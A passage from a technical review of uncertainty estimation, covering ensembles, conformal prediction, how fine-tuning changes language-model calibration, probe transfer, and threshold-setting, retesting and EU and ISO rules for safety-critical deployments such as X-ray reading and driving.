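| MiniImageNet / CIFAR-100 | 0.816 | 0.804 | 0.842 | 0.841 |
| BloodMNIST / PathMNIST | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| PathMNIST / BloodMNIST | 0.894 | 0.447 | 0.884 | 0.860 |

The two medical tests used the same transformer architecture and swapped the familiar and OOD data. Laplace did well in one direction and worse than chance in the other. The ensemble also fell from first place to third, behind dropout and DDU, so its good average record doesn't guarantee it is the best choice for a particular hospital. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues report variation over seeds only for the CIFAR-10 row, so small differences in the other rows may be due to chance.

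**BatchEnsemble** saves memory by giving its members a shared weight matrix W. Member i uses

W_i = W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ),

where ∘ multiplies matching entries and r_i and s_i are two learned vectors. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate members need about 1,050,000 weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need about 266,000. The saving in computation is smaller, because each member still has to process the input.

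Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) found that BatchEnsemble's members hardly differ (*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*). They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with five seeds and used SVHN as the out-of-distribution set.

| Method | Mutual information, CIFAR-10 | Mutual information, SVHN | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | – | 0.893 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.022 | 0.122 | 0.884 |
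| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.888 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.277 | 0.924 |

On SVHN, BatchEnsemble's members disagreed only about 4% as much as the deep ensemble's, and BatchEnsemble detected OOD images no better than a single network. Dropout produced much more disagreement but didn't improve detection either, so more disagreement alone isn't enough to improve detection. The original BatchEnsemble experiments got better results with larger networks and longer training. Zamyatin and colleagues suggest that much of that improvement came from the added capacity, but they haven't tested the members' diversity at that scale.

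Distillation trains one new network to reproduce an ensemble's output. It makes sense when a user has enough compute to train an ensemble but not to run it. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) mentions it as a way to compress an ensemble. If the new network learns only the average probabilities, it can't distinguish ambiguous inputs from inputs on which the ensemble's members disagree, since both can average to (0.5, 0.5).

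Learning a Dirichlet distribution instead can preserve the difference. If half the members predict (0.99, 0.01) and half predict (0.01, 0.99), the Dirichlet that matches the mean and variance of their predictions has a total concentration of about 0.04. The total concentration is very large if they all predict (0.5, 0.5). An evidential network that adds 1 to each evidence value can't represent the first case, because its total concentration is at least 2 with two classes.

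Distillation brought the clearest gains on CIFAR-100 in the experiments by Shen and colleagues. But the distilled network is still a single network with its own feature extractor. If it is trained only on familiar images, its training doesn't constrain how well it reproduces the ensemble's disagreement on unfamiliar ones. It therefore needs the same retraining and OOD tests as any other single-pass method.

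### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled calibration data to turn any score into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate, rather than trying to produce a better score. The calibration examples must be separate from the training data.

For classification, one possible score is s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x), where p is the network's probability for label y. With n calibration examples and a permitted error rate of α, the procedure is:

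1. Calculate the score of the correct label for each calibration example.
2. Set the threshold q to the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
3. For a new input, return every label with a score of at most q.

The resulting set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α if the calibration and deployment examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. The new example's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 combined scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than q.

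This guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the network, but a poor score makes the sets larger and less useful. Suppose there are ten classes and the score is a random number unrelated to the image. Each label then has about a 90% chance of being included, so the sets contain the correct label 90% of the time but have nine labels on average. A very good network could achieve the same coverage with about one label per set.

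Recalibrating after each retraining therefore restores the guaranteed coverage, even if the scores have changed. The prediction sets for individual inputs can still change, because two networks can both reach 90% coverage while being uncertain about different X-rays.

The 90% is also an average over all inputs and possible calibration sets. Coverage could be 95% for the 90% of X-rays that come from the usual scanner and only 45% for the rest. With 99 independent calibration examples, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. More calibration data reduces this variation but not the differences between groups of patients.

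As Gillis and Trappenberg point out, exchangeability fails when deployment data come from a different distribution. If a hospital calibrates on one scanner and then installs another, coverage could fall far below 90%, and the sets might not get larger to signal the drop. If an image belongs to none of the known classes, no set can contain the correct label. Conformal prediction therefore can't replace OOD detection.

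### What several networks still share

Training several networks mainly reduces the effect of the random seed. Their averaged predictions are more stable than a single network's, and their disagreement gives some indication of how much a single network's prediction depends on chance. Methods that vary only dropout masks, last-layer weights or small adjustments to shared weights reduce this effect less, because their predictions all come from one training run.

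The members of an ordinary ensemble share any weakness that comes from their architecture, training recipe or data. Training each member on a different resample of the data would reveal some of the missing variation, but resampling can't add kinds of images that the dataset lacks.

Another option is to build an ensemble from different architectures. Abe and colleagues did this with networks of similar accuracy. On shifted data, these ensembles did no better than expected of a single network with the same performance on ordinary data. The experiment measured prediction quality, not OOD detection, so mixing architectures might still help flag unfamiliar inputs. Someone with enough compute for several networks could compare a mixed ensemble with an ordinary one on the inputs they most need to detect.

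## Language models: how fine-tuning changes single-pass confidence

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one evaluation of the network. For these models, "single-pass" means that the uncertainty estimate comes from one generated answer. Multi-pass methods generate several answers to the same question and compare them.

A base model is a language model pretrained to predict the next token of ordinary text. In post-training, developers fine-tune the base model on example answers, human preferences between answers, or rewards for correct answers. Most users work only with the tuned model, so post-training affects the confidence scores they see.

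### What the scores measure

The simplest score is the probability that the model gave to its own answer. Multiplying the token probabilities penalises long answers, so researchers often use the geometric mean,

p̄ = exp((1/T) Σ ln p_t),

where T is the number of tokens and p_t is the probability of token t. Another common score is the entropy of the next-token probabilities.

Both scores reflect ambiguity and choice of wording as well as lack of knowledge. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the model is certain about the city, but its most likely answer has a probability of only 0.5. A model that gave the same three probabilities to Paris, Lyon and Rome would get the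 same score. Multiple-choice questions avoid the wording problem because the answer is a single letter.

Other scores use the hidden states, the vectors inside the network that serve as features. A density score measures how unusual these vectors are compared with those from familiar text, as DDU does for images, so it is meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from the hidden states whether an answer is right. Because its training labels include every kind of error, it estimates total risk rather than epistemic uncertainty alone. Total risk and epistemic uncertainty should be close for factual questions with one clear answer.

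### Why confidence can change when knowledge doesn't

Pretraining minimises the log loss, which is lowest on average when predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a model that is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time. Lowering its confidence to 60% on those questions would reduce the loss, and they argue that pretraining is unlikely to leave an error that is so easy to correct.

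Rewards for correct answers work differently. Suppose a model has learned that, for some type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If it gives A with probability q, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest at q = 1. The best policy is always to answer A, so the token probability rises from 0.6 to 1 although the model has learned nothing new.

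*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that the best policy under such a reward puts all its probability on a single response. This claim is too strong, because any split of probability between two correct wordings would also earn the full reward, so such rewards allow this concentration but don't always require it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Its loss for one pair is −ln σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant, and Δ measures how far training has favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Alignment Paradox* that the gradient always pushes Δ upwards, even if the model knows nothing about the subject. But if people disagree about which answer is better, the best Δ is finite. For example, if 80% prefer the same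 answer, the best βΔ is ln 4, or about 1.4.

Some experiments support the idea that post-training redistributes probability among answers a model could already give. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) compared versions of one model on competition mathematics. The version trained with rewards solved more problems when each version had 16 tries, but the version from before that training solved more with 256.

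A tuned model can describe a probability distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), the researchers added increasing fractions of the instruction-tuning update to a base Qwen2.5 model. The average distance between the requested and the actual distribution rose at every step, from 0.198 for the base model to 0.459 with the full update.

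### Comparing versions of the same model

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 drew attention to the problem by showing that the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was higher after post-training than before. It covered one model, and *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) notes that the report did not analyse how the distribution of scores had shifted.

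*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It tests each tuned model with and without the chat format, which separates the effect of the weights from that of the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with chat | ECE, base | ECE, tuned without chat | ECE, tuned with chat |
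|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every tuned model was more accurate and worse calibrated than its base model. On average, tuning raised the ECE by 0.131 and the chat format added another 0.027, so most of the damage is in the weights. (The paper describes the ECE as covering all four answer options, but a model that was always certain and 58% accurate would then score only about 0.21. The figure of 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B fits the chosen answer alone.)

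Asking the tuned model whether its answer is correct doesn't avoid the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model the same answers, sometimes as its own and sometimes as the user's. On average, the models assigned "true" a probability 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be their own.

Huang and colleagues used 22,267 factual questions to track one Llama 3.1 8B model through the public Tülu 3 training stages. They counted an answer as confident if its geometric mean token probability was at least 0.95. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

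| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| Fine-tuned on example answers | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8.0% |
| Then DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Then rewards for correct answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13.5% |

After fine-tuning, confident errors rose from 63 to 852, but confident correct answers also became almost four times as common. The error rate among confident answers roughly tripled from the base model's 4.1%, which is about what we should expect when confidence is at least 95%.

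The exact figures may be unreliable because the paper's accuracy results conflict. One table shows Mistral-7B's overall accuracy falling from 52.3% to 41.6% with tuning, while another shows it rising on both datasets. Answer length also affects the number of confident errors. A Mistral-7B fine-tuned on example answers made 13 such errors, compared with 186 for its base model, largely because it replied in full sentences, whose optional words lowered the average probability.

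Other studies also show that training on preferences or rewards can increase overconfidence. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with rewards on mathematics problems, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of the ECE due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though accuracy improved. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the base version and the one fine-tuned only on example answers were better calibrated. Fine-tuning on example answers still uses the log loss, which may explain the difference.

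The effect is not universal. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports that ordinary confidence in the Tülu and OLMo models did not change significantly between DPO and the final reinforcement learning stage, after correction for multiple tests. Its comparisons between stages used questions that both versions of a model answered correctly, so they would miss an increase in confident errors.

Müller and colleagues tested up to 20 models and found that many instruction-tuned ones, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one answer option. Among models trained to reason before answering, gpt-oss and Magistral also concentrated their probability on one option, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept theirs spread out and were calibrated about as well as the base models or better. The developers have not published their training settings, so the cause is unknown.

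The measured effect of fine-tuning also depends on how calibration is defined. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) measures the calibration of entropy over generated text rather than the accuracy of answers. By that measure, instruction tuning reduced calibration error in most model families.

### Preserving early uncertainty during fine-tuning

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, proposed early uncertainty anchored calibration (EUA-Cal). They noticed that ECE often reaches its minimum early in training and then rises while accuracy barely improves. EUA-Cal uses the network from that early point as a reference for the rest of training:

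1. Train normally up to an epoch chosen on validation data, then freeze a copy of the network.
2. Record the copy's class probabilities p_early for each training example.
3. Average the copy's features for each class, giving more weight to examples it classified confidently. Convert each example's similarity to these averages into a second set of probabilities, q.
4. Train with the loss L = cross-entropy + α KL(p_early ‖ p) + β KL(q ‖ p), where p is the current prediction and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

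For a single example, the prediction that minimises this loss is

p = (label + α p_early + β q) / (1 + α + β).

With α = β = 0.2, an example that both references gave a probability of 0.6 gets a target of 0.89, while one they both gave 0.99 gets a target of 0.997. Label smoothing would give both examples the same target. EUA-Cal therefore limits confidence mainly where the early network was unsure.

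To test the method when the question set changes after fine-tuning, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on school science questions (ARC-Easy), then evaluated it on harder science questions (ARC-Challenge), another science set (SciQ) and everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA). The "best alternative" column gives the lowest ECE among ten other calibration methods. The method with the lowest ECE was always an evidential network.

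| Test set | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, best alternative | ECE, EUA-Cal | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.183 | 0.111 | 0.093 | 79.8% | 77.6% |
| SciQ | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.254 | 0.161 | 0.125 | 72.1% | 73.1% |

EUA-Cal cut the ECE by roughly half or more on every changed set, though it lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by about two points. The ECE on CommonsenseQA was still more than seven times as high as on ARC-Easy, so good calibration on the fine-tuning subject did not fully carry over. The choice of reference network also affected calibration. When Xie and colleagues trained and tested on ARC-Challenge, the ECE was 0.036 with an early reference and 0.097 with a late one.

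The language-model tests measured calibration, not how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so they don't establish that EUA-Cal would help with abstention. They also used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, so EUA-Cal's effect under DPO or reward-based training is unknown.

For DPO, Huang and colleagues instead capped the margin between preferred and rejected answers. This reduced confident errors by 35% after eight passes through the preference data, but by only 2% after one pass, when few margins had reached the cap.

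### Whether probes and density scores transfer

*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of single-pass feature by training a linear probe on each, using five language models and seven question sets. The features included hidden states, attention patterns, token probabilities and a density score called SATMD. Simple probes on raw hidden states or attention were hard to beat on the question set used for training, and 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough for useful results.

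All features did worse on average when the questions changed, especially when the format also changed, for example from open questions to multiple choice. Raw hidden states and attention lost much of their advantage. The features Srey and colleagues single out as more robust summarise token probabilities or the spread, rather than the density, of the hidden states. More complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones.

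How well a correctness probe works on new kinds of questions also depends on the layer it reads. *DECK* (2026) tested one probe at each of four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On held-out trivia questions, all four scored between 0.70 and 0.74. On SelfAware, a different question set, the probes at layers 16 and 32 failed and those at layers 8 and 24 worked only weakly, so testing on trivia alone would not have shown which layers to avoid.

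A result for one model family does not predict the result for another. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted correctness probes on one of three question sets, tested them on the others without refitting, and compared their accuracy with a baseline that always guesses the more common outcome. The Llama probe beat this baseline by 18.9 percentage points on its own question set and by 15.2 on the others. Gemma's probes had a larger advantage than Qwen's on their own question sets, but both did worse than the baseline, on average, on new ones.

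The best evidence about reusing a probe after fine-tuning comes from probes for harmful requests. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to the instruction-tuned and distilled versions. Tuning rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

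Geometry helps explain this. If rotation is the only change, a probe keeps cos θ of the separation between classes, which is still 0.82 at 35 degrees. Movement at right angles to the probe's direction also leaves its output unchanged. A Mahalanobis or density score responds to movement in many directions, so it might rate every input to the tuned model as unfamiliar unless the user refits it. Tsatsos did not test density scores or correctness probes, and a change in confidence could affect correctness probes more.

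One model can also judge another's answers without access to the hidden states of the model that wrote them. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) found that this can work even across model families, although smaller judges generally did worse on answers from stronger models. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained such probes to detect claims that a source text doesn't support. On a second benchmark, their AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering, but they transferred less well to dialogue and summaries. Replacing the judging model still requires fitting a new probe.

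### Comparison with sampling several answers

Generating several answers and grouping them by meaning solves the wording problem, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Müller and colleagues compared four ways of estimating uncertainty in long scientific answers from instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Only agreement among ten sampled answers was well calibrated. Scores based on token probabilities and the models' own stated confidence failed systematically.

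Post-training can make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers per question and found that base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many tuned models were overconfident. Huang and colleagues found that the entropy over groups of answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51, close to chance, for tuned models. In 68.4% of the tuned models' confident errors, repeated sampling produced the same wrong answer.

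These studies used different questions, prompts and metrics, so they don't settle when sampling is reliable. Sampling is also limited because every answer comes from the same weights. If tuning has put nearly all the probability on a false answer, the model will keep repeating that answer.

Srey and colleagues also compared probes with methods that sample five answers. They trained the probes on short benchmark questions and tested them on individual claims in longer texts about subjects such as books, cities and films. Neither approach was consistently better. The best probes were among the strongest methods for Qwen3-8B, but for Gemma and Llama, scores that needed no training were often as good or better. Some combinations of feature and subject performed close to chance. A probe needs only one answer, so it is a reasonable choice when sampling would take too much computation, if the operator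 has labelled answers on the relevant subject to test it.

### What carries over from image classifiers

The training recipe changes confidence in both vision and language models, and higher accuracy does not guarantee a better uncertainty estimate. In the EUA-Cal paper, Xie and colleagues saw calibration worsen late in training for a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and Llama3-8B, and the same remedy reduced ECE for every kind of network they tested. In both fields, uncertainty estimates can also be good on familiar data but poor after the data shifts.

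The findings about architecture are harder to transfer to language models. The comparisons above are between versions of a model with different post-training, or between whole model families, which differ in data and training as well as design. None isolates the effect of residual connections, spectral normalisation or the number of features, and none repeats pretraining with new seeds to measure how much an individual score varies.

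The experiments that measured feature density under different image-training recipes also have no counterpart for fine-tuned language models. A direct test would fit the same density head separately to a base model and its tuned version, using the same familiar text, and compare how the two rank the same unfamiliar questions.

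## Setting a threshold, deploying and retesting

A validation applies only to the trained network, uncertainty estimator and threshold that were tested together, and only to the kind of data they were tested on. Anyone deploying a network where errors have serious consequences, such as a hospital using one to read X-rays, has to choose and test all three together.

### Write a requirement that a test can fail

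Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for a network that detects stop signs. The example starts from the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that the vehicle's safety analysis allows. Hawkins uses the camera's frame rate and the vehicle's braking distance to turn this limit into a requirement that the network detect the sign in 95% of frames where one stands within 80 metres. Another requirement limits false detections, because braking for no reason can cause a rear-end collision.

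An uncertainty requirement can follow the same pattern. For the X-ray network, it might allow automatic reports on at most 10% of images from an unlisted type of scanner, and referral of at most 5% of ordinary images to a radiologist. These limits determine how much test data the hospital needs. To show with 95% confidence that the system accepts fewer than 10% of the unfamiliar images, the hospital needs to test 29 independent ones and find that the system accepts none. A 1% limit would require 299 images, again with none accepted.

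### Compare pairs of network and estimator

Each candidate should be a network paired with an estimator, because an estimator that works on one network can fail on another. The baseline is the plain softmax score from the same trained network. If the estimator doesn't clearly beat that baseline at the required job, its extra settings aren't worth having.

The uncertainty score should also suit the task. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman and colleagues show that, for abstention, the score should be based on the same loss used to measure errors. Suppose only the predicted class matters, and a network gives one image the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) and another (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). If these probabilities are right, the first prediction is wrong half the time and the second 40% of the time. But the second has higher entropy (1.23 nats against 0.69), so a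 system that abstains based on entropy would reject it first. One minus the largest probability ranks the two correctly. For OOD detection, mutual information worked best in their experiments, but it can't be computed from a single softmax output.

### What one threshold does in a day

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day, and 1% of them are OOD. The operator uses the plain Mahalanobis score with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs and so rejects about 495 of the 9,900. The table applies the FPR95 values that *Mahalanobis++* reports for three downloaded ImageNet networks, all using this same estimator.

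| Network | FPR95 | Familiar inputs rejected | OOD inputs rejected | OOD inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 25.7% | 495 | 74 | 26 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 54.2% | 495 | 46 | 54 |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 495 | 4 | 96 |

The monitor is useless with the third network, since rejecting 5% of all inputs at random would catch slightly more OOD inputs, about five. Operators could not tell this from the number of alarms, which is 569 a day with the first network and 499 with the third. Even with the first network, only 13% of the rejected inputs are OOD, so reviewers mostly see ordinary ones. Switching to an estimator that scales features to unit length would reduce the number of OOD inputs accepted with the third network from 96 to about 45.

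The 1% is an assumption, and these benchmark rates stand in for field rates, which the operator doesn't know before deployment. The benchmark's OOD inputs are photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes, whereas a hospital's might be images from a new scanner, or images of children when the training data contained only adults.

A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 10,000 frames in under six minutes, and the same threshold would reject about 495 familiar ones. A driving system would therefore have to accept far more than 95% of familiar frames, or react only when several frames in a row score high. FPR95 doesn't predict how well either approach would work.

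### Set the threshold on held-out data

The threshold should come from familiar data that was not used to train the network, fit the estimator or choose between candidates. A density head fits its training features closely, so those features tend to score as more typical than the features of new familiar inputs. A threshold based on the training features would therefore reject more than 5% of familiar inputs after deployment.

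A small held-out set gives an imprecise threshold. With 400 independent inputs, the share of familiar inputs that the threshold rejects in use will usually lie between about 3% and 7%, or 280 to 710 a day in the example. With 10,000 independent inputs, the range narrows to about 450 to 540 a day. Neighbouring video frames and multiple X-rays of the same patient are not independent, so the operator should count scenes or patients instead of images.

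Like a conformal guarantee, the 5% is an average, so the rate for one scanner can be much higher. The 5% average holds only while the data resemble the held-out set.

The 95% is a benchmark convention. An operator who can assign a loss to each kind of mistake can choose the threshold with the lowest total loss on held-out data that include OOD examples. Suppose each review has a loss of 1 and each accepted OOD input a loss of 100. The daily loss in the example is then 569 + 2,600 = 3,169 with the first network and 499 + 9,600 = 10,099 with the third. Accepting everything would give a loss of 10,000, so using the third network's monitor is slightly worse than having no monitor.

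### Test the shifts expected in use

Hawkins lists the ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage in which the stop-sign network must work. People who took no part in development assemble the final test images. These images include difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light, some of which are created artificially. Engineers then increase one condition at a time until the network fails. In the example, the chosen network met its performance requirement up to a haze level of 0.5.

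All of these tests measure how well the network finds signs. An operator who relies on an uncertainty estimate should also record, at each level of haze or rain, the share of inputs that the system accepts and the error rate among them. The network that finds signs best may not do best on these two measures. Hawkins's network starts from weights learned for a truck and is trained with mixup. In Krumpl and colleagues' comparison of ResNet-50s, mixup was associated with higher accuracy but worse OOD detection.

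Valentin proposes testing for feature collapse by withholding part of the training data and checking that the trained network doesn't map it to the same features as data it was trained on. A hospital could leave out every image from one scanner. This takes an extra training run, and the hospital will deploy a different network from the one it tested, so the result is evidence about the training recipe. Testing the recipe properly also requires repeating the run with several random seeds.

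### Define the fallback

When a model rejects an X-ray, a radiologist can read it instead. A moving vehicle can't wait for a person, so in Hawkins's example, rejecting an image that is too dark or noisy can trigger a safe state elsewhere in the vehicle.

Some systems need a prediction for every input. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, point out that an OOD score can cast doubt on a prediction but doesn't supply a better one. Their method blends the network's prediction with a fallback that the user specifies:

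p(y | x) = T(x) p_network(y | x) + (1 − T(x)) p_fallback(y | x).

The weight T falls towards 0 as the input's Mahalanobis distance grows. A small added network learns how fast T should fall, using only held-out familiar data. For classification, the method blends the logits. The default fallback is a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the network's predictions on the training data.

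Suppose a network estimates that an obstacle is 100 metres away, with a standard deviation of 1, while the fallback has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. With T = 0.5, the blend has a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 29. The wide spread is a useful warning, but a car that plans its braking for 75 metres will crash if the obstacle is 10 metres away. The car still needs a rule for when the spread is large, such as slowing down. And if feature collapse keeps the feature-space distance small, T stays close to 1 and the fallback has little effect.

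### Monitoring in aviation and driving

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, describe three complementary kinds of monitor and apply them to a network that finds the runway during landing:

- An operational design domain monitor checks that conditions such as position, speed and weather are ones the designers intended.
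- An OOD monitor checks that the image resembles the training data.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that this particular network is about to fail, for example in its internal states or in objects that disappear between frames.

The out-of-model-scope monitor is necessary because, as in the tests on shifted data, unfamiliarity is only a rough proxy for error.

Valentin cites a 2022 report by the US Federal Aviation Administration on landing guidance for small aircraft from a single camera. The report includes an empirical evaluation of a network that estimated the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway, along with the uncertainty of that estimate.

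*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) tests a monitor that uses learned fuzzy rules to check a car's perception system. The evaluation penalises missed perception errors and also counts unnecessary interventions, which make the perception system less available. Such experiments provide little evidence of how an estimate holds up over years of routine service.

After deployment, the operator should track the rejection rate for each scanner or camera. The operator also needs to check a random sample of accepted inputs, because any OOD inputs the monitor misses will be among them. In the daily example, checking 100 accepted inputs a day for 30 days would find about eight OOD inputs with the first network and 30 with the third.

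### One score, two scores or several networks

A single pass is reasonable when the deployed network has itself passed the tests, the fallback requires few resources, and a later step can catch errors the score misses.

A system that must catch both unfamiliar inputs and likely misreadings will usually need a second signal, such as a softmax score alongside a density score. But each signal adds false alarms. If each rejects 5% of familiar inputs, the two together reject between 5% and 10%, or up to 990 a day in the example. Setting each to reject 2.5% keeps the total at or below 495 a day, but each signal then misses more of the inputs it should catch.

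An ensemble of several networks is worth the extra computation if retraining changes many individual decisions and the ensemble beats the best single-pass candidate on the operator's own tests. It won't correct a weakness that all its members share.

The system should not decide automatically if no candidate meets the requirement, there is no safe fallback, or the operator can't obtain realistic examples of the inputs the system must reject. The network may still be useful for other tasks, such as sorting X-rays by urgency while a radiologist reads every one.

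### Changes that void a validation

A change to the features or the incoming data can make a validation invalid even if accuracy stays the same. The choice of retests in the table is a judgement based on the image experiments, not an established rule.

| Change | Cheapest adequate retest |
|---|---|
| New backbone | Refit the estimator, compare it with softmax again, reset the threshold and repeat every test |
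| New pretraining checkpoint | The same as for a new backbone, even if the layers are identical |
| Fine-tuning | Refit the estimator, reset the threshold and rerun the stored familiar, OOD and shift tests |
| Different augmentation | The same as for fine-tuning, with extra tests of the conditions that the augmentation imitates |
| Compression | Run both versions on the stored test inputs and compare individual decisions; if they differ, retest as for fine-tuning |
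| New sensor | Record new familiar and OOD test inputs with it, check accuracy and error ranking, and reset the threshold |

Augmentation needs the extra tests because a network trained on artificial fog may give foggy images features similar to those of ordinary images. The OOD score would then stop flagging fog, which is harmless only if the network's predictions on foggy images are also correct.

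Compression here means storing the weights with fewer bits or removing some of them. Distillation produces a new network, so it needs the same retest as a new backbone.

With stored test inputs, most of these retests need little more than computing time. Retesting after switching to a new sensor takes the most work, because the old test images no longer represent what the network receives. It is also the easiest retest to overlook, because the network's weights don't change.

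### What standards and law require

None of the three main documents for these systems appears to require a particular uncertainty method. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) gives guidance on using any AI method in safety-related vehicle functions. It explains how to build an assurance argument, a structured case that a particular system is safe enough. It sets no detailed product requirements, on the grounds that applications vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly. Its clauses cover threshold design, measures during operation, and revalidation after retraining. ISO's August 2024 draft covers uncertainty quantification and OOD data in an "informative" annex, which gives advice but sets no requirements.

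ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, such as a camera system that can't make out a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 extends its concepts to AI, and the description of ISO 21448 in that document mentions no uncertainty method.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy and its metrics in the instructions for use. They may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The article names no uncertainty method, but it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could become more specific.

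Declared accuracy would be a poor guide to how well the monitor performs in the daily example, because the augreg2 network is slightly more accurate than the augreg one but lets through twice as many OOD inputs. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify broader legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions.

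The duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as those in education and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives medical devices as an example of these products, so the later date probably applies to the X-ray network.

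Article 15 does not apply to cars, because the motor-vehicle approval laws are in Section B of Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex I*). Only a few provisions of the Act apply to products in that section (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). The 2026 regulation moved machinery there too, which affects many robots. The Commission must write the relevant high-risk requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

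A technical change can also require a new conformity assessment. The European Commission's text of *Article 43* requires one after a "substantial modification", and *Recital 128* gives a change of software architecture as an example of a change that may need one. Neither specifies whether a new backbone or a round of fine-tuning counts, so the provider has to judge whether the change could affect compliance. The retests above would help with that judgment.

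Systems on the market before the 2027 and 2028 dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so replacing the backbone of an older medical system could bring it under Article 15 for the first time. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.
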